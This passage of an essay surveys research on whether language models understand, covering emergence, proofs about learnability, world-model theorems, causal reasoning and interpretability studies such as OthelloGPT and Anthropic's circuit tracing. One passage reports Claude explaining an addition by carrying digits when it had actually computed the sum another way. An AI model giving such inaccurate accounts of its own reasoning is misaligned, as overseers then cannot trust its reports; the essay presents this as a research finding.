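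Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models solve much harder problems using many more circuits, the groups of weights that carry out particular tasks. Their analysis took a lot of manual work, and they could measure the network's hidden progress only after they knew what it was progressing towards. Even then, they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come. The example shows that training can replace memorized answers with a general method, but not how often this happens in large language models.

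### A test that looks for simpler descriptions

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence from larger models that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His study of scoring rules couldn't establish that, because a property can emerge from the parts without appearing suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a fluid, whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of molecules. Its flow is emergent because engineers can predict it from a few quantities, such as total mass and pressure, without tracking individual molecules.

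They propose the same standard for language models. A new ability should count as emergent only if the network has also formed some compact internal organisation that explains it, so that researchers can predict what the network will do without following every weight. They list five signs to look for and expect at least some of them to be present:

- a new organisation appears as the system grows;
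- the system changes rapidly from one state to another, as water does when it freezes;
- it uses compressed representations to work better;
- it finds a new set of basic elements in which to encode regularities;
- what it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

Test scores alone can't meet this standard. A program may fail completely until someone adds the last missing line and then work perfectly, but nobody would call its success emergent. Krakauer and colleagues also contrast language models with fluids. A fluid's complexity comes from simple parts that all follow the same rules, while a language model takes in a vast amount of structured knowledge from human writing, and training adjusts each of its weights individually. The more information about the world that writing contains, the less surprising it is that a model trained on it can do what it describes.

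They don't discuss the network that learned to add, but it meets several of their signs of emergence. It has more than 200,000 weights, yet five frequencies and a few lines of trigonometry account for 95% of the variation in the scores it gives to possible answers. The network uses sines and cosines as a new set of basic elements to compress the table of sums. There is no evidence that it uses what it has learned on other tasks, and its size stayed fixed. There is still a good case that its ability to add is emergent, even though anyone could have predicted that a network might eventually learn to add.

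Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence for emergence in large language models suggestive but incomplete. They consider claims about internal models of the world the most provocative, and they mention a study in which loss fell sharply as a new internal structure for syntax appeared. But in most cases nobody knows whether an improvement in scores reflects this kind of internal change.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator is capable, but it can't notice that two of its functions are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. A physicist can recognise that gravity and the electric force both weaken with the square of the distance, and apply the same idea to sound. They take intelligence to mean doing more with less, as the physicist does by reusing one idea, and they think language models mostly do more by using more resources.

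Krakauer and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which people and monkeys learned associations between symbols that depended on a hidden context. Both could learn this by trial and error, and their brain activity came to reflect the context. But people could reach the same pattern of brain activity within minutes if someone explained the task to them. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that an instruction can reorganise an LLM in this way. A model can carry out a new task described in a prompt, but that doesn't show whether the description changed how the model represents the problem or only which familiar method it used.

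Efficiency may be too strict a test of understanding. A language model might need far more text than any person could read and still learn a correct general method, like the chess master who took ten years to learn. It could then understand what the method applied to, though Krakauer and colleagues might not call it intelligent.

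## What has been proved about learning cognition from data

A model that needs more text than anyone could read might still learn a correct method if enough text and computing power exist. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that no realistic amount would be enough to learn human cognition as a whole. They argue that no learning method, present or future, can produce human-like behaviour from examples in a feasible amount of time.

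Van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is computation, which means that some program behaves as people do, but argue that nobody could find that program by training. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the more sweeping claim that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can generate will capture. They also reject an argument based on universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as one likes. Van Rooij and colleagues can accept those theorems, because the right weights may exist and still be impossible to find.

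### Learning human behaviour from examples

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a program that behaves like a person. She can draw examples from a distribution *D*, each pairing a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method. Each situation is a string of *n* binary digits, and her program must fit in a fixed amount of memory.

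The standard for success is very low. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours, and people might show any of three in a given situation. A program that picks at random does something human-like with probability 0.03. Dr Ingenia's program *A* only has to beat that figure by a small margin, on average over situations:

probability that *A*(*s*) is human-like ≥ chance + *ε*(*n*)

The margin *ε*(*n*) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*, the program would need a probability of 0.04. Her method also doesn't have to produce such a program every time, and its probability of succeeding can be small, within the same kind of limit.

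The group's theorem is that no tractable method can do this. A method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second roughly 40 trillion years.

#### The proof

The proof links Dr Ingenia's task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that pair strings of digits with a 0 or a 1, and must decide whether some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

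Suppose Dr Ingenia had a tractable method. We could give it these examples, treating the strings as situations and the 0s and 1s as human behaviour, and then test the resulting program on fresh examples. If a perfect program exists, the method has a reasonable chance of finding one that does better than chance, and repeating the procedure makes failure very unlikely. If no such program exists, nothing the method finds will do better than chance. Her method would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

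In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. A tractable way of learning them would therefore also give tractable solutions to a huge family of problems, including many in scheduling and logic, none of which has a known tractable solution. Most computer scientists think no such solutions exist, but nobody has proved it, so the conclusion that learning efficient programs is intractable depends on that assumption.

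Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems of the next few decades will be "decoys" that resemble human minds only until someone tests them carefully. They don't think modelling one ability at a time would avoid the problem. If learning the separate abilities and combining them were both tractable, learning the whole would be tractable too, which the theorem rules out.

#### Whether the proof is about human data

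Computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the meaning of *D* changes during the proof. *D* starts out as the distribution of what people do in various situations, but later stands for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that worked on human behaviour might fail on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and then it couldn't be used to solve that problem.

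He shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels", every step stays the same, so the proof would show that no tractable method can learn to classify those photographs. Networks have classified them successfully since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness, which is trivial for a statistical learner.

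Guerzhoy reads the proof as establishing only that no tractable method can learn *every* distribution that a short program can generate. Computer scientists have known this for decades. Cryptographers rely on functions that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it, and no one expects a network to learn those functions from examples. Human behaviour is much more orderly. A chess player's moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Photographs also have order, in their edges and surfaces. Learning methods have biases that make some kinds of order easier for them to find, and a bias that suits human behaviour could make that behaviour much easier to learn.

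Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. He also considers repairing the argument by finding some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a cipher. People can follow the steps of an encryption procedure, but they usually need pen and paper, and the procedure may be easy to learn if the training data include their intermediate steps. Leaving out those steps, or a secret key, makes the problem hard again, but then the learner lacks information that the person had.

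Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a full answer. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has stressed online that *D* isn't completely arbitrary, because an efficient process has to be able to generate it. He replies that this condition still allows plenty of data that no human would produce. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that real engineers face a harder task than Dr Ingenia, because real data are messy and incomplete. Real data do have those problems, but Dr Ingenia has to cope with distributions that real engineers will never meet, so her task may be harder overall.

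Language models are also hard to reconcile with the group's conclusion, because they predict people's choice of the next word far better than chance. A guess spread evenly over 50,000 tokens gives the right one a probability of 0.00002, while a loss of 2.2, the threshold that Du and colleagues found, corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.11. The group could reply that text is only a small part of human behaviour, and that their theorem concerns how quickly the difficulty grows as situations become more complex. But a theorem about growth sets no limit at any particular level of complexity, so it can't by itself show that the situations people deal with are too complex for machines.

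#### Evolution and children

If finding a human-like program is so hard, it seems puzzling that evolution managed it. The group could say that evolution never had to match an existing pattern of behaviour and could have produced countless other kinds of mind. This is a reasonable answer, but it restricts the theorem to the imitation of people. A network that developed a different kind of cognition would not have to solve Dr Ingenia's problem, just as evolution did not.

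Van Rooij and colleagues also consider such questions about evolution. They cite earlier work by three of them that used the same mathematical tools to examine claims that an ability could have evolved.

Children are a harder case for the group. A child learns to behave like the people around her partly by watching them. She also acts and gets responses, and evolution has given her biases that help her learn. But Dr Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same biases. If cognition is computation and human behaviour were impossible to learn from examples in practice, it would be hard to explain how children learn from them. The group could argue that children rely on more than examples, or that they only ever deal with situations of limited complexity. Either way, engineers could do the same as children, since they can train systems that act and don't need those systems to handle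 unlimited complexity.

### What a capable agent must encode

Another theorem seems to favour the opposite side. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. In the 1990s, by contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to the world directly, without an internal representation of it.

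Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each possible next state has a fixed probability *P* that depends on the current state and action. They define a world model as any list of estimates of these probabilities whose errors stay within some limit.

The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses actions based on the goal and what has happened so far. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to repair a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent can be imperfect, within a permitted failure rate *δ*. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. It has to meet this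 standard for every goal up to a given depth *n*, though the proof uses only a small selection of them.

#### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for recovering the probabilities from the agent's choices. The procedure uses goals that make the agent choose between two incompatible options. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.8, and we want to find this number by watching an agent that is good at achieving goals. We tell the agent that it will pull the lever ten times, but must first press one of two buttons to bet on the result.

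If the options are "at least eight openings in ten pulls" and "seven or fewer", a good agent bets on at least eight, which has a probability of 0.68. If they are "at least nine" and "eight or fewer", it bets on eight or fewer, because the probability of at least nine is only 0.38. This switch shows that about eight openings in ten pulls are typical, so we can infer from the agent's choices alone that the probability of an opening is near 0.8. More pulls make this estimate more precise.

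For an agent that meets the standard, the theorem limits the error in each recovered probability:

error ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

With *P* = 0.8 and *δ* = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.60 for goals of depth 2, which makes the estimate almost useless, but it is at most 0.06 for goals of depth 101. With goals of depth 1,001, the probability can be estimated to within 0.06 even from an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, because succeeding at all over such long sequences requires a lot of information.

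Rare events are harder to recover. If *P* is 0.001, the limit on the error for depth 101 and *δ* = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore know very little about rare events.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that those agents don't need a world model. For example, an agent that has one pull to open a door only has to know which of two levers is more likely to work. It doesn't need to know whether their probabilities of working are 0.8 and 0.3 or 0.6 and 0.5.

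The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and more so as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This matters because real systems rarely come with a guarantee that they won't fail badly at something.

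#### How far the theorem reaches

Several of the assumptions rarely hold outside such experiments. The agent sees the complete state of its environment, while a doctor cannot see everything happening inside a patient. The probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible changes such as breaking an egg. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to extend the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

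The theorem doesn't apply directly to pretraining, which trains a model to predict text rather than to reach goals. It is more relevant to models that take actions over many steps, such as those that write and test software. But it applies to such a model only if the model succeeds at a wide range of long tasks.

Richens and colleagues point out that the older "good regulator" theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller responds to each state in a fixed way. People often cite it as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. But a controller that did the same thing in every state could satisfy the theorem without modeling the system. The new theorem is stronger because it shows that the environment's real probabilities can be recovered.

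The result also supports an argument for critics. If general competence requires an accurate model of the environment, then training a general agent is at least as hard as learning that model. Richens and colleagues accept that some domains may be too complex or unpredictable to model accurately, and that an agent in them would have to keep learning as it acts.

#### Whether such a model is understanding

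The theorem is about information that someone could extract from an agent's behaviour. LOOK-UP, the table of times and distances for falling objects, shows why extractable information isn't enough for understanding on a model-based account. If the table lists a distance of 19.6 metres for a fall of two seconds, anyone who knows the formula *d* = ½*gt*² can work out that *g* is 9.8 m/s², but LOOK-UP never uses *g* to calculate anything.

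The same could be true of an agent. A table that listed the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and so would count as having a world model. Like Block's table of conversations, it would be too large to build, but the proof doesn't depend on how the agent works inside. Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown that an agent uses its model to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what it knows. Researchers would still need to look inside an agent to check whether it plans with its model.

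An ability-based account, on which understanding consists in handling a wide range of new tasks, is easier to satisfy. The theorem adds little to it, though, because any agent that meets the theorem's assumptions can already handle such tasks and so counts as understanding.

The theorem shows that, in environments like these, a system can't become broadly competent without any information about how its world works. This makes it most useful against deflationists who grant that a system could become broadly competent but think it might do so without such information. The theorem also supplies a step missing from the argument that good prediction requires understanding, at least for agents with long goals, because they can't succeed without information about what produces the outcomes.

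### What observations leave open

Even a perfect world model of this kind may leave out what causes what. Richens and colleagues describe an environment in which two features change together because one affects the other. An agent can plan perfectly using their combined probabilities without knowing which is the cause. If the environment changed, for example because someone disconnected one feature from the other, the agent would need to know. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

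Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who recommended causal models, arranges questions about causes in three levels, from lowest to highest: what we can expect after observing something, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. Answers at one level generally do not settle questions at higher levels.

Suppose Ana records her exercise and her mood for 100 days:

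| | Good mood | Bad mood |
|---|---|---|
| Exercised | 40 | 10 |
| Did not exercise | 10 | 40 |

She was in a good mood on 80% of the days when she exercised and 20% of the days when she didn't. If this is only because exercise improves her mood, exercising every day would put her in a good mood on 80% of days. But if it is only because being in a good mood leads her to exercise, she would still be in a good mood on just half of all days, even if she made herself exercise every day.

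Both explanations predict the same table, so recording another 10,000 days would make the percentages more precise without showing which is right. A statistical learner that predicted Ana's mood from her exercise could reach the lowest possible loss and still be unable to predict what would happen if she changed her routine. Extra assumptions sometimes help, for instance if the records show that her mood improved only after she exercised. An experiment would be better. Ana could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to exercise, so that her mood could no longer influence the decision.

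Even experiments can leave open what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. If half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it, the drug may do nothing. Or half the patients may recover only if they take it, and the other half only if they don't. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway in the first case, but not in the second.

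#### Causal parrots

Pretraining is more like reading Ana's records than tossing her coin, because the model observes text and can't change it. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that LLMs therefore cannot be causal, although they can talk about causes. The paper uses structural causal models to explain why LLMs sometimes answer causal questions correctly. A structural causal model is a set of equations that specifies how each variable depends on others, so that one can calculate the effect of changing a variable.

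Zečević and colleagues then describe a "meta" version, whose variables stand for causal facts about some other model, such as a textbook's statement that smoking causes cancer. These facts are correlated in text, as when passages about smoking and cancer also mention what happens to people who quit. The researchers conjecture that an LLM answers a causal question correctly when its training text contained the relevant correlations. It would then be repeating causal knowledge that people had written down. Their experiments suggested that the LLMs of the time did even this poorly.

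Text records more than which events occur together, because people also write about what they did and what followed. An article about a trial that randomly assigned people to exercise reports the result of an intervention, even though the reader only observes the article. The causal hierarchy therefore allows a model to learn the effects of actions from text, since it only rules out inferring those effects from passive observations of the events alone, which people can't do either.

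People can understand that smoking causes cancer even if they learned it from others, just as a physics teacher can understand physics without having discovered anything. Someone who understands the claim can work out that a tax that reduces smoking should eventually reduce cancer, and that banning ashtrays probably won't do much. If LLMs are causal parrots, they should fail at questions that require combining causal facts in ways no text already has. The conjecture predicts this failure, but the hierarchy doesn't prove it.

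Andrew Lampinen and colleagues went further in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), asking whether a learner could pick up a strategy for finding causes even if its training data didn't contain the answers. For example, someone who had read about enough randomised trials could work out that Ana should toss a coin without having read anything about her.

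In one study, agents learned to imitate recordings of an expert that first experimented with a set of variables and then used what it had discovered to reach a goal. The agents took no actions of their own during this training. When they were later allowed to act, they could use experiments to discover and exploit causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. Language models trained only to predict text could also follow this strategy when the prompt included a few examples of experiments with explanations.

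The agents got their new causal knowledge from the experiments they carried out at the end, so this result doesn't contradict the hierarchy. It shows that passive training can teach a learner how to experiment, as long as the learner can then act. A chatbot that can only answer questions can't toss Ana's coin, but it can suggest that she toss it and reason about the results she reports. A chatbot that can run software can change a line of a program and see what happens.

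## What researchers find inside trained networks

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a network by changing numbers inside it and seeing how the output changes. They can do this more precisely than anyone can with a brain, because they can read every number inside the network and rerun it on the same input as often as they like. Working out what the numbers represent is much harder.

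### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers usually examine a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one particular fact from the network's internal numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the tense of a sentence. She runs thousands of sentences through the model, records the numbers at one layer, and trains the probe to use them to classify each sentence as past or present. If the probe is right about sentences that weren't in its training data, the information is present at that layer.

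Information can be present without affecting the output. A program could contain both LOOK-UP's table of falling objects and EQUATION's formula, work out each distance both ways, and print only the table's answer. A probe would find *g* inside this program, just as it would inside EQUATION.

A researcher can tell the two programs apart by intervening on them. Changing *g* from 9.8 to 19.6 changes EQUATION's answer for a two-second fall from 19.6 metres to 39.2, but doesn't change the combined program's answer. This test matters on a model-based account of understanding because a system might contain the right model without using it.

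Probes and interventions can both mislead. A powerful probe may compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network. For example, a probe given a list of chess moves could learn to work out the position, although the list doesn't state it. Researchers therefore compare a trained network with an untrained one, or use probes too simple to work out much on their own. An intervention may change the output only because it damages the network. The most convincing interventions produce a specific new output that the researchers predicted.

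It also helps to decide in advance which kind of understanding a finding would be evidence for. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. A model has conceptual understanding if one internal state connects the different ways something can appear, such as "spider" and "the animal that spins webs". It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces a collection of separate facts with a compact procedure that links them, as the network that learned to add on a circle did. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience could accept all the findings and still deny that the models understand.

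### A board learned from lists of moves

The best-known test of these ideas uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and a player needs to know the current colours to find a legal move.

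In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. They did not give it the rules or a board. A separate symbol represented each of the 60 playable squares, and nothing indicated which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

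To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorising whole games couldn't explain the result.

The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while probes with one extra layer and a non-linear function were wrong on as few as 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same kind of non-linear probe was wrong on more than 25%, so the probe alone can't explain the low error rate.

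Li and colleagues intervened by changing the network's internal numbers until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves it included and legal ones it left out. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They also tried boards that no legal game could produce, which the network had therefore never encountered in training, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

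#### A simpler way to read the board

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white. Their failure had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

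It is easy to see why this defeated the earlier probes. Suppose the network stores +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Write the turn as +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If +1 also stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then:

colour = stored number × turn

A linear probe can add these two numbers but can't multiply them, so it can't work out the colour. It can, however, easily read the stored number. The linear probes that Nanda and colleagues trained to look for "mine" and "yours" were right about up to 99.6% of squares.

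This also made the intervention much simpler. Li and colleagues had adjusted the network's numbers in many small steps, whereas Nanda and colleagues added a single list of numbers at each layer to turn "yours" into "mine". The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Baldwin later rebuilt the linear probes and also reported nearly perfect edits in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (2024).

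The board doesn't fully explain how the network finds legal moves, however. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes settles on the right legal moves before the layer where the probes can read the complete board. This becomes more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler methods may be enough at that stage.

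#### Many local rules

In 2024, other researchers examined how the network works out the state of the board, and their best guess was that it combines many local rules. One unit roughly follows the rule that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should be marked as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake. It also applies only to those squares, so the network needs other rules for the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a compact procedure.

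A person would apply the same disc-flipping rule after every move. The network can't do this for a whole game, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers in which to carry out successive steps. Some of the untidiness may therefore come from the transformer's design rather than from a failure to learn.

In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, the network has state-of-the-world understanding of a very small world, because it tracks the board and uses it to choose moves. The local rules are evidence against principled understanding. The result is strong evidence against the claim that a learner trained only on sequences of symbols can learn only correlations between them. It doesn't bear on Bender and Koller's claim about communicative intents, because moves in a random game don't express any.

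In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero internally represents the best moves later in the game, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on them. Leela receives the board directly and is trained to win, so looking ahead helps it, whereas the Othello network only had to find legal moves.

### Tracing the steps to an answer

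Language models are much harder to examine, because nobody has a complete list of what they might represent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. They trained a more readable network to imitate part of its computation. This substitute's units, called features, often correspond to recognisable things, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers traced which features strengthened which others on the way to an answer. Because the substitute might have worked differently from Claude, they checked these connections by changing the activity inside Claude itself.

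Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that "Austin" tends to follow "Dallas" and "capital". But there was also a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both an association and a chain of two facts.

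In a second case, researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude wrote a different second line ending in "habit". Claude outputs one token at a time, but it had represented a word several tokens ahead and written towards it.

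The third case was the sum 36 + 59. Claude used much the same compromise as the imaginary learner that found the last digit of 47 + 38 separately from its approximate size. One group of features estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. If the estimate lies between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 fits. The last-digit features were also active outside arithmetic questions, for example when the model predicted the year of a journal volume, which required adding the volume number to the year before the journal began.

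When asked how it had got 95, however, Claude described adding in columns and carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition in the text it was trained on. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. So one can't learn how a model reached an answer just by asking it. The calculation could still be cognition, since people also give sincere but false accounts of their own reasoning.

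The Dallas case is evidence of state-of-the-world understanding, since the model connected two facts about particular places. The addition case comes closer to principled understanding, because a last-digit rule covers countless sums, but the model combines that rule with rough estimates instead of using one exact procedure. Beckmann and Queloz call such combinations "parallel mechanisms" and consider them a major difference between models and people.

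Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are successes and may not be typical. Outsiders can't repeat the work on the same model because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable and that it can explain them, though it did publish the unflattering result about addition.

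### Concepts a model could put into words

In July 2026, another Anthropic team went looking for the concepts that a model is ready to mention, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change in a middle layer would affect what the model outputs at that point or later in the text:

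*J* = average of (change in the final layer) / (small change in this layer)

Each layer's state is a list of numbers, so *J* is a table with one entry for each pair of numbers, one from the middle layer and one from the final layer. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts. Multiplying a middle layer's numbers by *J* and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging matters because a state might lead to "spider" in one odd context for reasons unrelated to spiders. A state that makes "spider" more likely across many texts is more likely to represent the concept of a spider.

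One test prompt began "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the state for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The expected new answer ranked first in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

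The swap might have changed the answer without changing any reasoning if the state for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8". To check this, the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model worked out the animal first and then the number of legs. Similarly, when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in that order.

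#### Present but not used

Another of the team's experiments shows why a probe isn't enough. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the model's internal state for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, yet the state affected only the answers to questions about the language. The model must have used some other information to keep writing in Spanish.

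The researchers also removed the ten strongest of these states at every position across a range of layers. When they used the widest range of layers, the model's score on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero, but it could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues think that writing the steps down means the model doesn't have to hold them internally.

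These findings are better evidence of state-of-the-world understanding than the Dallas case because they come from many questions and several models. They also suggest that attributing understanding to "the model" as a whole can be too coarse, since the same model treats a passage as French when asked about it and as Spanish when continuing it.

#### What outsiders made of it

Anthropic invited several outside experts to respond and published their comments as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a sort of working memory. He had received an advance draft, so he and two junior colleagues could try the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public.

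Nanda's team used the lens to find and change concepts in translation tasks, but their experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thought a weaker model or his team's mistakes might explain the failures. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

Nanda suggested a reason for that last result. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could add a general state for French things to a state for capitals, and the sum might be close to "Paris". Changing "France" would then change the answer even though the model had never first found "France" and then looked up its capital. Nanda doubted that this explained the results from Claude, because there the two swaps took effect at different depths. He thought his own questions had probably been too easy to show which explanation was right.

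The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, found the similarities striking but said that important parts of it had yet to be demonstrated in models. Four other commentators, from the research organisations Eleos AI and Rethink Priorities, pointed out that the paper hadn't shown that Claude contains separate specialised processes, which makes it less clear what the workspace would be connecting. The theory concerns consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. The swaps are evidence about reasoning whether or not the comparison holds.

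The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss most of what a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete.

### Good predictions without the right map or law

A network can also predict well with a poor internal model of what it predicts. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* describes a network that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on street directions in Manhattan. Its directions were accurate 99% of the time, but the map the researchers reconstructed from its output included roads that don't exist, some of which jumped across Central Park or ran diagonally through the grid.

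*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) explains how a network can give such good directions with such a bad map. Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are going to the same place. The streets ahead are the same for both, so a network with a single map should allow both the same continuations. Vafa and colleagues found that their network often didn't. A probe could usually identify the current corner from the network's internal numbers, so they contained the taxi's position even though the network didn't treat it consistently.

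This inconsistency made the network bad at handling detours. When the researchers forced detours on about 1% of turns, the share of trips it completed correctly fell to about two-thirds. Another network, trained on random routes instead of the shortest ones, did much better. Its training data included more unusual turns, so the training more strongly favored learning how the streets connect.

Li and colleagues' experiments also support this. Their Othello network trained on championship games made illegal moves about 5% of the time, and the board was harder to read from its activations than from those of the network trained on random games. The championship data set was also far smaller, so the variety of the moves may not be the only reason for these results.

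#### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, which should have been easy if the network had been using Newton's law. But its answers were poor. The formula that best described them wasn't Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

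A circular orbit shows how this can happen. If a planet moves 10 degrees around its star each week, a network can predict its next weekly position by adding 10 degrees to the last one. The prediction is perfect, but the method involves no force, and it works whatever the mass of the star. Real orbits need a more complicated rule, but Kepler showed that it needn't involve gravity.

The study is therefore evidence that the network has state-of-the-world understanding of where planets go, but not principled understanding of why. This result is a serious problem for Sutskever's claim that predicting well means understanding the reality that produced the data, because the predictions were nearly perfect and the reality was a single short law. It doesn't conflict with the theorem about world models, which covers only agents that pursue goals.

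A supporter can reply that the test is demanding. A person who had only watched planets move might also fail to work out the forces from a few examples, and it took Newton to do it. The network might also contain information about forces that brief further training didn't bring out. But if the network had one general model of how planets move, the further training should at least have led to the same wrong formula each time.

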